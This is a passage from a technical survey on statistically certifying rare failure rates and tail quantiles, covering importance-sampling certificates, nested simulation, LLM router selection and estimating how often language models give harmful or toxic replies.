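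The 1/n rate is no advantage over plain testing when failures are rare, because the binomial limit is 3/n if no test fails. With W = 2, the range term of the weighted limit is about 17/n. Reducing that term to 0.0001 takes about 172,000 tests, nearly six times the 30,000 that plain testing takes, with no failures, to bring its whole limit that low. The full weighted limit also includes the estimate and the variance term.

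With enough tests, the weighted limit becomes tighter than the plain-testing limit. If plain testing would produce k failures, its limit exceeds the true rate by about (1.64√k + 1.6)/n. With an ideal S and rare failures, the weighted limit exceeds the true rate by about 17/n, so it is tighter once k is above about 90. At a failure rate of 0.0001, k reaches 90 after about 900,000 tests. The quadrotor comparison was far beyond that point, since a million plain tests of the quadrotor contain about 13,700 failures. Weighted certificates can therefore tighten the limit on a failure rate that plain testing could already measure, but they don't reduce the number of tests needed to certify that failures are very rare.

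### Why a better inequality cannot fix this

Part of the gap between 172,000 and 30,000 is slack in the inequality. The rest would remain with a perfect one.

Divide all possible cases into 9,999 groups with equal deployment probability, slightly above 0.0001 each. The probabilities that a proposal Q assigns to the groups add up to 1, so at least one group is no more likely under Q than under P. Now imagine a policy that fails in exactly that group. Its failure rate is above 0.0001, but n tests from Q all miss the group with probability at least

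(1 − 1/9,999)ⁿ,

which stays above 5% until n reaches about 30,000. With fewer tests, an evaluator who certifies a rate of 0.0001 whenever no test fails would be wrong about this policy more than 5% of the time. The argument holds for every fixed Q, including one fitted with great care to the failures of earlier policies. A certificate that assumes nothing about where failures lie therefore cannot get below the failure-free minimum of plain testing.

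With a defensive mixture, the minimum number of tests is W times as high if S never reaches the group. Only the tests from P can then find it, and they make up a share 1 − α = 1/W of the total. With W = 2, the evaluator needs 60,000 tests, about 30,000 of them from P.

That minimum is achievable. Since X is at most W, its mean G(t) is at most W times the probability that a test fails. If G(t) is above u, each test fails with probability above u/W, and n tests all pass with probability below (1 − u/W)ⁿ. An evaluator who decides beforehand to certify only if no test fails can therefore use n = W·ln(1/δ)/u tests. The table compares the methods for W = 2.

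| Method | Failure-free tests needed to certify 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling, binomial limit | 30,000 |
| Weighted, certifying only if no test fails | 60,000 |
| Weighted, limit for non-negative terms | 120,000 |
| Weighted, empirical Bernstein | 172,000 |
| Weighted, Hoeffding | 600 million |

Known failures raise the minimum number of tests further. If a policy already fails at a rate of 0.00005 in a well-explored region, hidden failures at a rate just over 0.00005 are enough to break the requirement. Ruling out those hidden failures takes at least about 60,000 tests under any proposal. Weighting can nearly eliminate the noise in the known part of the rate, but it does not reduce this minimum.

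Betting certificates remove some of the slack without requiring a failure-free campaign. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the policy is safe. Each test multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ·(u/W − X/W),

where the evaluator chooses the stake λ before seeing the test's result. If the policy is unsafe, G(t) is above u and the expected factor is at most 1. Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality for processes of this kind, then gives a chance of at most δ that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ. An evaluator who sees it get there can certify the policy.

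With λ = 1 and no failures, this happens after about 60,000 tests, the minimum for W = 2. But a single failing test with the full weight of 2 would then reduce the wealth to nearly zero. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* uses stakes of at most 1/2, which roughly doubles the number of tests needed when none fail but makes the certificate far less sensitive to a single failure.

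Because Ville's inequality covers every number of tests at once, the evaluator can check the wealth after each test and stop early. The empirical-Bernstein limit holds only for a number of tests fixed beforehand. An evaluator who keeps testing until that limit passes has an error rate higher than δ.

### Knowledge that reduces the number of tests

The argument above relied on a policy that fails in an arbitrary place. An evaluator who can rule out such policies can certify a policy with far fewer tests.

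The most direct form of this knowledge is a smaller bound on the weights of the failing cases alone. If every case that scores above t has weight at most W_t, then W_t can replace W in the limits at that threshold. In the ice example, suppose the evaluator can prove on physical grounds that the controller always stops in time on roads without ice. Then W_t is 0.02, while W is 1.98. With 1,000 tests, the limit on G(30) falls from 0.018 to about 0.0016. Working downwards on a 5 km/h grid, the evaluator would typically certify a quantile of 40 km/h with 1,000 tests and 35 km/h with 10,000.

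*Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* stresses that this bound must be known independently of the certifying tests. Seeing failures only on ice is not enough to establish it. In the earlier fog example, the true quantile is 40 km/h, but 10,000 tests without fog would typically produce a false certificate of 35 km/h.

Proofs about the software can supply such a bound. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) alternate between proving that a program behaves the same way throughout a region of inputs and sampling in the regions where the proof fails. Their example is a small safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of use. An automated solver proves the rest safe in one call. The remaining tests all come from the 0.57%, which makes each about 175 times as informative as a plain test. Certifying an overall failure rate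 of 0.01% then requires certifying a rate of only about 1.7% within this region, which takes about 170 failure-free tests instead of 30,000.

In importance-sampling terms, the proposal is P restricted to the unproven region, and every possible failure has weight 0.0057. On programs whose rare failures cluster in particular regions, Ray and Thakkar's tool needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling to certify the same interval. The tool handles deterministic programs with whole-number inputs that vary independently, and its proofs cover only linear arithmetic. A large neural network is much harder to analyze this way, but the code around it, such as an emergency brake that overrides it, may not be.

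Known structure in the score can also give a guarantee from a finite number of tests. If an engineer can prove that impact speed never rises as the initial gap gets longer, one safe run proves that any run with a longer gap and otherwise identical conditions is also safe.

A weaker option is to bound the probability of failures that the tests might miss. If incident records justify a claim that failures outside the explored region have probability at most ε, the evaluator can certify the explored region using that region's small weight bound and add ε to the result. This makes the assumption explicit, but the certificate is then only as reliable as the evidence for ε.

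### Choosing among several policies

Developers often test several candidate policies and deploy the one with the best certificate. Without a correction for this selection, the certificate is invalid, because the lowest limit is often too low by luck. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 identical policies, each tested separately. If each limit holds with probability 95%, the lowest holds only if all 100 do, which has probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

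They correct for this by using δ′ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K) for each of K candidates. For 100 candidates, δ′ is about 0.0005, and each policy needs about 76,000 failure-free tests instead of 30,000 to certify a failure rate of 0.0001. If all the candidates face the same test scenarios, their results are dependent, and the safe choice is δ/K, which is almost equal to δ′.

The correction adds few tests per candidate, but running a separate test campaign for each of 100 candidates takes many. Importance sampling can reduce the total, because one set of weighted tests can serve many policies. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* studies this for routers, rules that decide which of several language models answers each request. An operator keeps a log of requests, each answered by a model chosen at random with known probabilities. To evaluate a router, the operator gives each request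 a weight of 1 divided by the logged model's probability if the router would have chosen that model, and zero otherwise. With five models chosen uniformly, W is 5 no matter how many routers the operator evaluates.

Suppose the best candidate has an exceedance probability of u − γ, so that γ is its safety margin. To certify it, the operator needs a limit that exceeds the estimate by less than about γ. The variance of a weighted exceedance is at most about Wu, so the variance term of the empirical-Bernstein limit is small enough when the number of logged requests n is of order

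Wu · log(K/δ) / γ².

The paper proves that no method can do better than this order on a family of problems where each candidate always uses its own model and the log contains that model with probability 1/W. The bound depends on the number of candidates only through a logarithm.

Now suppose the operator has stored only the weighted successes, w·1{h ≤ t}. Every failure then appears as a zero, whichever model caused it. The variance of these terms is of order W(1 − u), and the required log grows to order

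W(1 − u) · log(K/δ) / γ².

At u = 0.01, that is about 99 times as many requests. If 10,000 requests are split at random between two models, each model gets 5,000, give or take about 50, and a model that fails 1% of the time has about 50 failures. If the log shows 50 fewer successes than expected for one model, the operator can't tell whether the model failed 50 times or received 50 fewer requests. The paper proves that no analysis of the stored successes can avoid this increase on the same family of problems.

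The operator can fix this without collecting new outcomes by storing two more totals for each router, Σw and Σw². Subtracting the weighted successes from Σw gives the weighted failures, and the same subtraction works with w² in place of w. These sums give the mean and variance of the weighted exceedances, and therefore the same empirical-Bernstein limit as the full log.

In simulations with γ = u/2, the log size needed for a 90% chance of certifying the safe candidate grew almost exactly as 1/u when the method used failures or model counts, but as 1/u² when it used only weighted successes. Raising the number of routers from 2 to 125, all sharing five models, increased the required log from 15,000 to 27,000 requests at u = 0.1. Skipping the correction for selection produced false certificates about 10% of the time instead of 5%. Choosing a router on one part of the log and certifying it on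 the rest is also valid, but took 1.4 to 1.9 times as many requests as a corrected certificate on the full log.

The paper also tests 32 routers on RouterBench, a public dataset of 36,481 prompts and five models, where the hazard score is the dollar cost of an answer. The table gives the number of logged requests needed for a 90% chance of certification when the model for each logged request was chosen uniformly at random.

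| Tail level u | Limit from weighted failures | Limit from weighted successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 7,300 |
| 0.05 | 1,900 | 26,700 |
| 0.01 | 8,600 | more than 300,000 |

Both columns use empirical Bernstein. A betting certificate reduced the 8,600 to 6,900. The difference also affected which router the operator would deploy. With 3,640 requests at u = 0.05, the repaired certificate always approved at least one router, and answer quality averaged 0.607. The certificate from successes alone approved a router in 0.3% of trials and defaulted to a reference router in the rest, and quality averaged 0.305 overall.

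A larger study used 98,000 answers to 14,000 reasoning problems from seven configurations of open-weight models, with the number of generated tokens as the hazard score. At u = 0.1, a betting certificate based on failures needed 4,300 requests, while empirical Bernstein based on successes needed 46,200. In a separate check, the selected router was certified to exceed the token budget on at most 9.7% of answers. On 2,000 new problems, 5.1% of its answers exceeded the budget. The certificate assumes that future requests come from the same mixture of problem types as the log.

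## When each hazard score is itself an average

When θ includes every source of randomness, one run gives an exact score. An evaluator may instead want to know how dangerous a scenario is when sensor noise varies from run to run, or how often a prompt leads a language model to give a harmful reply. The hazard score h(θ) is then an expectation, such as a crash probability, and the evaluator must estimate it from repeated runs. At u = 0.001, the tail quantile q is the crash probability that only one scenario in a thousand exceeds.

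### Two layers of sampling

The evaluator draws θ₁, …, θₙ from Q as before, but θ now describes only the scenario. At each θᵢ the policy runs m times under deployment conditions, with results Yᵢ₁, …, Yᵢₘ between 0 and 1. For a crash probability, each result is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The inner mean ĥᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ stands in for h(θᵢ), and the rest of the procedure stays the same:

G̃(t) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · 1{ĥᵢ > t}, q̃ = inf{t : G̃(t) ≤ u}.

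Each weight depends only on the scenario, because the evaluation differs from deployment only in how scenarios are chosen. Below, Ĝ and q̂ are the estimates that the same scenarios would give if the evaluator knew their exact scores.

### Why the estimate converges

For a single scenario, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|ĥᵢ − h(θᵢ)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

By the union bound, the probability that at least one inner mean differs from its true score by more than ε is at most the sum of the probabilities for each mean. That sum is at most 2n·exp(−2mε²).

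Suppose they all are. A scenario whose true score is above t + ε then has an inner mean above t, and a scenario whose inner mean is above t has a true score above t − ε. Since weights are never negative,

Ĝ(t + ε) ≤ G̃(t) ≤ Ĝ(t − ε).

Setting t = q̂ + ε in the right-hand inequality gives G̃(q̂ + ε) ≤ Ĝ(q̂) ≤ u, so q̃ ≤ q̂ + ε. Setting t = q̃ in the left-hand inequality gives Ĝ(q̃ + ε) ≤ G̃(q̃) ≤ u, so q̂ ≤ q̃ + ε. The two estimates therefore differ by at most ε.

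Now suppose m/log n tends to infinity. For any fixed ε > 0, 2mε² eventually exceeds 3 log n, and the probability that any inner mean is off by more than ε is then at most 2/n². These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one, q̃ is within ε of q̂ for all large enough n. By the exact-score proof, q̂ → q when Q covers the tail and G(t) < u for every t above q, so q̃ → q under the same two conditions.

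With n = 2,000 scenarios, ε = 0.05 and an accepted failure chance of 0.05, the bound requires

m = ln(2 × 2,000/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 2,260,

or about 4.5 million runs in total. Doubling the number of scenarios adds only about 140 runs to each, but halving ε quadruples m.

The union bound is stricter than consistency requires, because the estimate can tolerate a few inaccurate inner means. Let A be the weighted share of scenarios whose inner mean is off by more than ε. The weights average at most 1, so the expectation of A is at most 2 exp(−2mε²), which tends to zero as m grows. G̃(t) lies between Ĝ(t + ε) − A and Ĝ(t − ε) + A, so q̃ converges to q in probability however slowly m grows. Zhu, Liu and Zhou (2015), in *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty*, prove convergence with probability one for plain sampling, also without a condition on the relative rates,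 but they assume that the score and the noise have a smooth joint density. In practice, the weaker requirement barely reduces the number of runs needed at small tail levels, because A has to be well below u. With ε = 0.05, bringing the expectation of A down to 0.0001 still takes about 1,980 runs per scenario.

### What happens if m stays fixed

If the number of runs per scenario, m, stays fixed, adding scenarios makes q̃ converge to a quantile of the noisy score ĥ instead of the true one. For example, if a controller crashes with probability 0.05 in every scenario, q is 0.05 at every tail level. With 20 runs per scenario, about 0.26% of scenarios have more than four crashes and 0.03% have more than five. At u = 0.001, the estimate therefore converges to 5/20 = 0.25, five times the true value. Even with 2,000 runs per scenario, it converges to about 0.066.

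A more realistic controller is safer in some scenarios than in others. Suppose the share of scenarios with a crash probability above t is (1 − t)¹⁹. The average crash probability is again 0.05, and q is 0.305 at u = 0.001. The estimate converges to 0.40 with 20 runs per scenario, 0.36 with 50 and 0.33 with 100.

All these errors are upwards, even though each inner mean is roughly as likely to be too high as too low. This happens because more scenarios lie just below the quantile than just above it, so noise of a given size moves more scenarios above the quantile than below it.

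Finance met this problem early, because valuing a portfolio in one future state of the market can itself take a simulation. Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, worked out the size of the bias. Write the inner error as Z/√m, where Z has mean zero. It moves a scenario across t if the true score lies between t − Z/√m and t. Expanding the density of the scores around t gives a term proportional to Z/√m, which averages to zero, and a term proportional to Z²/m, which doesn't. The noisy exceedance probability is therefore

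G_m(t) ≈ G(t) − (1/(2m)) · d/dt [f(t)·s²(t)],

where f is the density of the true score under P and s²(t) is the average variance of a single run among scenarios with score t. Dividing by f(q) turns this into a bias in the quantile of about b/m, with

b = −(1/(2f(q))) · d/dt [f(t)·s²(t)] at t = q.

For the controller above, s²(t) = t(1 − t) and b = 10 × (0.305 − 0.05) ≈ 2.5. With 100 runs per scenario, the predicted bias is 0.025, which matches the limit of 0.33.

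The formula requires the same kind of smooth joint density that Zhu and colleagues assume. Crash counts don't strictly meet this condition because they are whole numbers, and the resulting rounding to multiples of 1/m adds an error of similar size. When every scenario has the same crash probability, the score has no density, and the bias shrinks only at the rate 1/√m.

The bias can also be downward. Suppose 0.2% of scenarios cluster around a crash probability of 0.9 and all the others are nearly safe. At u = 0.0019, q lies near the lower edge of the cluster, where the density is rising. Noise spreads the cluster out, which lowers the estimate and makes the policy look safer than it is.

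### Splitting a fixed budget

With k runs in total, more scenarios mean fewer runs at each. Write V/n for the variance of the quantile estimate, so that V = ψ²/f(q)² in the notation of the normal limit. Since n = k/m, the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias, is about

V·m/k + b²/m².

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m = (2b²k/V)^(1/3), n = k/m,

so m grows like k^(1/3), n like k^(2/3), and the mean squared error falls like k^(−2/3). Ordinary Monte Carlo, where each run gives an exact score, achieves k^(−1).

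For the controller with q = 0.305 under plain sampling, V is about 1.3. The best split of a million runs is about 4,700 scenarios with 213 runs each, which gives a typical error of about 0.021. The design from the union bound, 2,000 scenarios with 2,260 runs each, uses 4.5 times as many runs but has a larger typical error of 0.026. It makes the inner means far more accurate than necessary and leaves only about two scenarios above the quantile.

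Importance sampling over scenarios reduces V but not b, which depends only on the policy and deployment. If a good proposal cuts V by a factor of 50, the best m rises by a factor of 3.7, and the mean squared error falls by a factor of about 14 instead of 50. An evaluator who improves the proposal should therefore also run each scenario more times.

The best split makes the bias about as large as the random error, which complicates confidence intervals. Zhu and colleagues prove that √n·(q̃ − q) has a normal limit when n/m² converges, but the limit is centred at zero only if n/m² tends to zero. Otherwise the interval needs a correction for the bias. They tested corrected 95% intervals on a normal score with normal noise, at the 5% tail level and with the exact bias known. The intervals contained the true quantile 93.9% of the time with 10,000 runs and 95.5% with 10 million. In real problems,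 estimating b requires estimating the slope of a density in the tail. This is harder than estimating the quantile, so it is safer to make m larger than the formula suggests.

A jackknife removes most of the bias without estimating b. The evaluator computes the quantile once with all m runs and once with each half, then doubles the full estimate and subtracts the average of the two half estimates. Halving the runs doubles the 1/m term in the bias, so that term cancels. For the invented controller with 100 runs per scenario, this gives 2 × 0.33 − 0.36 = 0.30. Gordy and Juneja analysed the method for exceedance probabilities. In their example, with a true probability of 1% and 32 inner runs, it cut the bias from 0.09 percentage points to about −0.003, but it raised the standard deviation of one scenario's contribution from 0.104 to 0.128.

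### Spending runs where they matter

Most scores need only be accurate enough to show which side of the quantile q they are on. By Hoeffding's inequality, about ln(1/δ)/(2d²) runs are enough to put a scenario whose score is a distance d from q on the correct side with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is one in a million and q is 0.305, about 106 runs are enough for a scenario with crash probability 0.05, while a scenario whose score is 0.02 from q takes about 17,000.

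A simple rule for the invented controller is to run each scenario ten times and drop it if none of the runs crashes. About two thirds of scenarios stop there. A scenario with a crash probability above 0.305 has less than a 3% chance of getting through ten runs without a crash, so the rule lowers the estimated quantile by at most about 0.001. Gordy and Juneja's version starts with one run out of 32 and stops if the result is far enough below the threshold. This reduced the average number of runs from 32 to 6.2. It also dropped a few scenarios that would have ended above the threshold after all 32 runs, which cancelled nearly all of the upward bias.

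Giles and Haji-Ali (2018), in *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation*, combine uneven allocation with a multilevel method. They first estimate the exceedance probability from many scenarios with few runs each, then add corrections from fewer scenarios with more runs each. Each correction measures how often the extra runs move a scenario across the threshold. These moves become rarer as the number of runs grows, so the levels with the most runs per scenario need few scenarios. To get a quantile, they adjust the threshold step by step until the exceedance probability equals u.

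The jump at the threshold makes these corrections erratic, because nearly all of them are zero and a few are ±1. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation*, smooth the jump by averaging over one outer variable before sampling the rest. In a braking test, that variable could be the initial gap. For each combination of the other conditions, the evaluator would find the gap at which the crash probability crosses the threshold, then compute the probability of a shorter gap. This works if the score is monotone in that variable. The method takes the same order of computation as Giles and Haji-Ali's, but the corrections no longer have extreme outliers.

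Regression goes further by sharing information between scenarios. Broadie, Du and Moallemi (2015), in *Risk Estimation via Regression*, fit the noisy scores by least squares to a combination of chosen functions of θ, such as the gap, the speeds and their squares, and use the fitted values as scores. The best choice is then m = 1, which uses the whole budget for new scenarios. A fixed m works here because the fit averages out the noise across scenarios. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) cites a similar result for quantiles, among other measures, when h is smooth enough.

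| Method | Mean squared error | Extra runs for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| Same m everywhere | k^(−2/3) | 1,000 times |
| Jackknife | k^(−3/4) | about 460 times |
| More runs near the threshold | k^(−4/5) | about 320 times |
| Multilevel with uneven runs | nearly k^(−1) | a little over 100 times |
| Regression | k^(−1), down to a floor | 100 times, until the floor |

The floor in the last row is the error that remains when no combination of the chosen functions matches h, and more runs don't reduce it. This error can be serious in safety testing. If a pedestrian detector fails only at one sun angle, a regression on smooth functions of the angle spreads that failure over neighbouring angles and makes the worst scenarios look moderate. Broadie and colleagues' convergence theorems also assume that the quantity of interest varies continuously with the score, which an exceedance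 probability does not.

When the inner randomness has a known density, the same run can also be used for several scenarios. For example, if two scenarios differ only in the strength of the sensor noise, a run from one can be reweighted and used for the other. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) gives a method for choosing runs so that every scenario reaches a target precision. In its experiments, the method needed hundreds and sometimes thousands of times fewer runs than simulating each scenario separately.

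Any uneven sampling scheme that relies on a pilot can neglect a scenario that happened to look safe in the pilot. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) met this problem when estimating a tail mean in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*. They use a pilot to find the states and actions where uncertainty affects the tail most, and query those more often. As a safeguard, they average the resulting query shares with shares based on how often the policy visits each state and action, which is the same idea as a defensive mixture. The leading variance is then at most twice that of the better of the two designs.

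Noisy scores need more care when scenarios are weighted than in plain nested simulation. In the ice example with 1,000 tests, each scenario without ice had a weight of 1.98, while the running sum only had to exceed 1. Those scenarios never reached the top of the list when scores were exact, but if noise lifts even one of them above the quantile, its weight alone ends the count, and q̃ is at least as high as its noisy score. The evaluator should rerun any scenario that has both a large weight and a high inner mean. The final score should use only the new runs, since the old ones are high partly because the scenario was selected for its high mean.

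### When the inner event is itself rare

An error of 0.05 is acceptable for a crash probability of 0.3 but useless for a prompt that produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts. The evaluator then needs a small relative error. Bernstein's inequality shows how many runs that takes. Let C be the largest value that one run can contribute to the inner mean, which is 1 without inner weights. The variance of a run is at most C·h, so the relative error exceeds η with probability at most

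2 exp(−mη²h / (C(2 + 2η/3))).

For 2,000 prompts with h = 0.0001, a relative error of 50% and a total failure chance of 0.05, this means about 1.05 million replies per prompt, or 2.1 billion in all.

Importance sampling inside each prompt reduces C. The evaluator draws replies x from a modified model that misbehaves more often, and multiplies each harmful result by the inner weight

v(x) = p(x | θ) / p′(x | θ),

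where p is the deployed model's probability and p′ the modified model's. If no harmful reply has an inner weight above 0.01, then C is 0.01 and about 10,500 replies per prompt are enough. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate harm rates for single prompts this way.

The inner weights v are used to compute each score ĥᵢ, and the outer weight wᵢ is how much prompt i counts when the evaluator sorts the scores. Multiplying the two weights together and averaging over all prompts and replies would give the overall rate of harmful replies, not a quantile across prompts.

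Consistency still holds if the inner weights have a known bound, though the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality is then divided by the square of that bound. The modified model must also be able to produce every harmful reply that the deployed model can. If it almost never produces one kind of harm, the inner means are too low for every prompt where that kind matters. These errors don't cancel, because the evaluator usually uses the same modification for all prompts. Very uneven inner weights make the highest scores too high instead. Most inner means come out too low, but among thousands of prompts a few contain one reply with an enormous weight, and sorting puts those prompts at the top.

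### Errors that no number of runs removes

The proof assumes that the average of the results converges to the score the evaluator cares about. With language models, another model often judges whether a reply is harmful. Angell and colleagues, for example, count a reply as harmful if an automated judge gives it at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. As m grows, the average for a given prompt converges to the rate at which the judge flags replies to it, so q̃ converges to a quantile of the flag rate.

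Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones, whatever the prompt. A prompt with harm rate h then has a flag rate of 0.01 + 0.89h. If the true quantile is 0.002, the estimate converges to about 0.012, nearly six times the true value. The evaluator can correct the estimate by inverting the formula, but an error of 0.001 in the false-alarm rate changes the corrected quantile by more than half its value.

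Errors that depend on the prompt are worse, because they change the order of the list. If harmless chemistry questions make up 0.2% of prompts and the judge flags 5% of the replies to them, the estimate at u = 0.001 is at least 0.05 even for a model that never does harm.

The inequality from the consistency proof also bounds this error. If the flag rate is within β of the true harm rate for every prompt, the two quantiles differ by at most β. To estimate β, people have to label a sample of replies. The sample has to include replies to prompts from further down the list, because labelling only replies to the top prompts would reveal false alarms but miss harmful prompts that the judge scored near zero.

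## What has been measured on language models

A language model can fail because a prompt is unusual, or because it happens to give a bad reply to an ordinary prompt. Studies of rare failures differ in whether they randomly sample prompts or replies. Most estimate the probability of failure at a fixed threshold rather than a tail quantile.

### What varies from test to test

Several studies fix the prompt and sample only the reply. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular query. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a model writes insecure code for a given task. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a fixed opening leads to text with a chosen feature, such as a particular word. In these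 studies, θ is the sampled reply, P is the model's own distribution of replies, and the hazard score is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also fix the prompt. But they give each reply a graded score and count the reply when its score falls in a chosen range.

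Other groups draw the prompt at random and make the reply deterministic with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares methods for the simplest case, where the event is a single output token. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, by Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), scores whole replies.

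*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) samples both queries and responses. Each query has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, and the goal is to estimate the probability that only one query in n reaches. This is the two-layer problem with u = 1/n, and no other study here sets out to estimate a tail quantile.

### Reading a quantile from several thresholds

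A failure probability is one point on the curve G. With a graded score, an evaluator can estimate G at several thresholds and find where the curve crosses u. A yes-or-no verdict gives only one point, which isn't enough to find the crossing this way.

Liu and colleagues had a small model with 33 million parameters continue a fixed story opening, and used a classifier to score the toxicity of each continuation. The table shows the estimated probability of reaching each toxicity score. Plain sampling used about a million continuations. The last two columns come from much smaller samples aimed at a score of 5, which Liu and colleagues reused for the lower thresholds.

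| Toxicity score | Plain sampling | Weighted ensemble | Method of Angell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000289 | 0.000285 | 0.000121 |
| 4 | 0.000122 | 0.000121 | 0.000078 |
| 4.5 | 0.000066 | 0.000068 | 0.000053 |
| 5 | 0.000044 | 0.000042 | 0.000045 |

At u = 0.0001, interpolating log G between neighbouring thresholds gives a quantile of about 4.2 for both plain sampling and the weighted ensemble, but 3.4 for the method in the last column. That method's estimate of G is accurate at a threshold of 5 but too low at every lower threshold, because a proposal tuned to replies scoring 5 or more seldom produces replies scoring 3 or 4. An evaluator who plans to scan thresholds should tune the proposal to the lowest one of interest.

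The weighted ensemble avoids this problem by drawing every token from the model under test. It starts N replies, each with weight 1/N, and pauses at intervals to group partial replies that seem about equally likely to end badly. Within each group it redraws a chosen number of replies in proportion to their weights, then divides the group's total weight equally among them. A group that seems likely to end badly can therefore get many copies, each with a small weight. The estimate of G(t) is the total weight of the finished replies that score above t.

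Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any grouping rule, and that it is consistent and has a normal limit if each group keeps a non-vanishing share of the replies. Their theorems concern a fixed threshold, but the two-threshold argument extends consistency to the quantile, since the same replies estimate G at every threshold. The usual sorting procedure then gives the quantile, with u in place of nu because these weights already add up to 1.

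The grouping rule still determines the precision. For another opening, where plain sampling gave a toxic rate of 0.0000124, the best rule cut the variance to a little under half that of plain sampling with the same number of replies. Grouping by the toxicity of the unfinished text alone increased the variance 2.6-fold. The reference rate rests on only 13 toxic replies among a million, so its standard error is about 28%. Average estimates that are 1%, 4% or 10% away from it therefore don't show which method is more accurate.

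### Harmful replies to fixed queries

Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful queries from a public benchmark and sampled 10,000 replies to each query from each of five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully when it gave a single greedy reply to each, but 74% of the queries drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 sampled replies. For Phi-4 the share rose from 1% to 27%. A test with one reply per query therefore gives little information about how often a model fails on that query.

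They then drew 1,000 replies per query from a version of each model that fails more often, and weighted the replies to correct for the change in model. They chose that version by running the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the queries, and used it for all of them. The weighted estimates matched the 10,000-reply references with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate failure rates around 0.0001.

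These references are too noisy to confirm accuracy at low rates. At a true rate of 0.0001, more than a third of them would be zero. Angell and colleagues leave out queries whose reference is zero, which distorts the comparison further. A query with a true rate of 0.00002 has an 82% chance of being left out, and if it stays in, its reference is at least five times too high. The comparison is informative for rates around 0.001 and above, but only rough at 0.0001.

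Angell and colleagues' proposal also mixes in the original model, but token by token. If the original model has a share of 0.9 at each token, no token's ratio exceeds 1/0.9, but the cap for a 100-token reply is (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000. A defensive mixture would instead choose one model to write the whole reply, so the same share would cap the weight at 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Angell and colleagues return to the original model after a set number of tokens, so later tokens have a ratio of 1. This helps the variance, but the cap may still be too large for a useful certificate.

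Liu and colleagues independently tested the method on three categories of harmful query, with 1,024 replies from Llama-3.1-8B. Plain sampling gave harmful-reply rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, while the method's estimates averaged 1.8%, 2.1% and 0.57%. But in the first two categories the proposal produced harmful replies 2.3% and 1.9% of the time, less often than the unaltered model. The test therefore shows how the method performs with a badly chosen proposal and doesn't contradict the original results.

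Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the queries 25 times each, without trying to trick the target, and the estimated harm rates changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 under the worst rewording. No direct test can check the first number, which might be too low because the proposal missed the most likely harmful replies. New samples supported the high estimates. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each query 100 times under ordinary sampling, it gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original queries and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

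### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Let h be a query's harm rate and G(t) the share of queries with a rate above t. If a deployed model receives n independent queries from the same distribution, the chance that at least one has a rate above t is

1 − (1 − G(t))ⁿ.

The worst harm rate among n queries exceeds t with probability one half when G(t) is about 0.69/n. The median of the worst harm rate among 1,000 queries is therefore the tail quantile at u ≈ 0.0007.

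Angell and colleagues used this formula to forecast the worst rate among unseen queries. They replaced G(t) with the share of evaluation queries above t. They cited extreme-value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws, but did not fit any of its distributions. Using 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, they predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70% well.

The test was easy. If the rewordings were split individually, as the paper's description suggests, nearly every question in the test also appeared in the evaluation part in a different wording, because the chance that none of a query's 25 rewordings fell there is 0.7²⁵, or about 0.0001. The forecast also cannot exceed the largest rate in the evaluation sample. With about 2,300 evaluation queries, the median forecast equals that rate for any n above about 1,600.

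To go further, Jones and colleagues assume a shape for the tail. They convert each query's probability h into a score

ψ = −log(−log h),

which rises with h, and assume that for high scores the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative. This is the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three types that extreme-value theory allows for the largest of many draws. Setting aψ + b equal to −log n gives

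ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a.

The printed formula has the wrong sign in front of b. The method fits a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, extends the fitted line, and converts ψₙ back into a probability.

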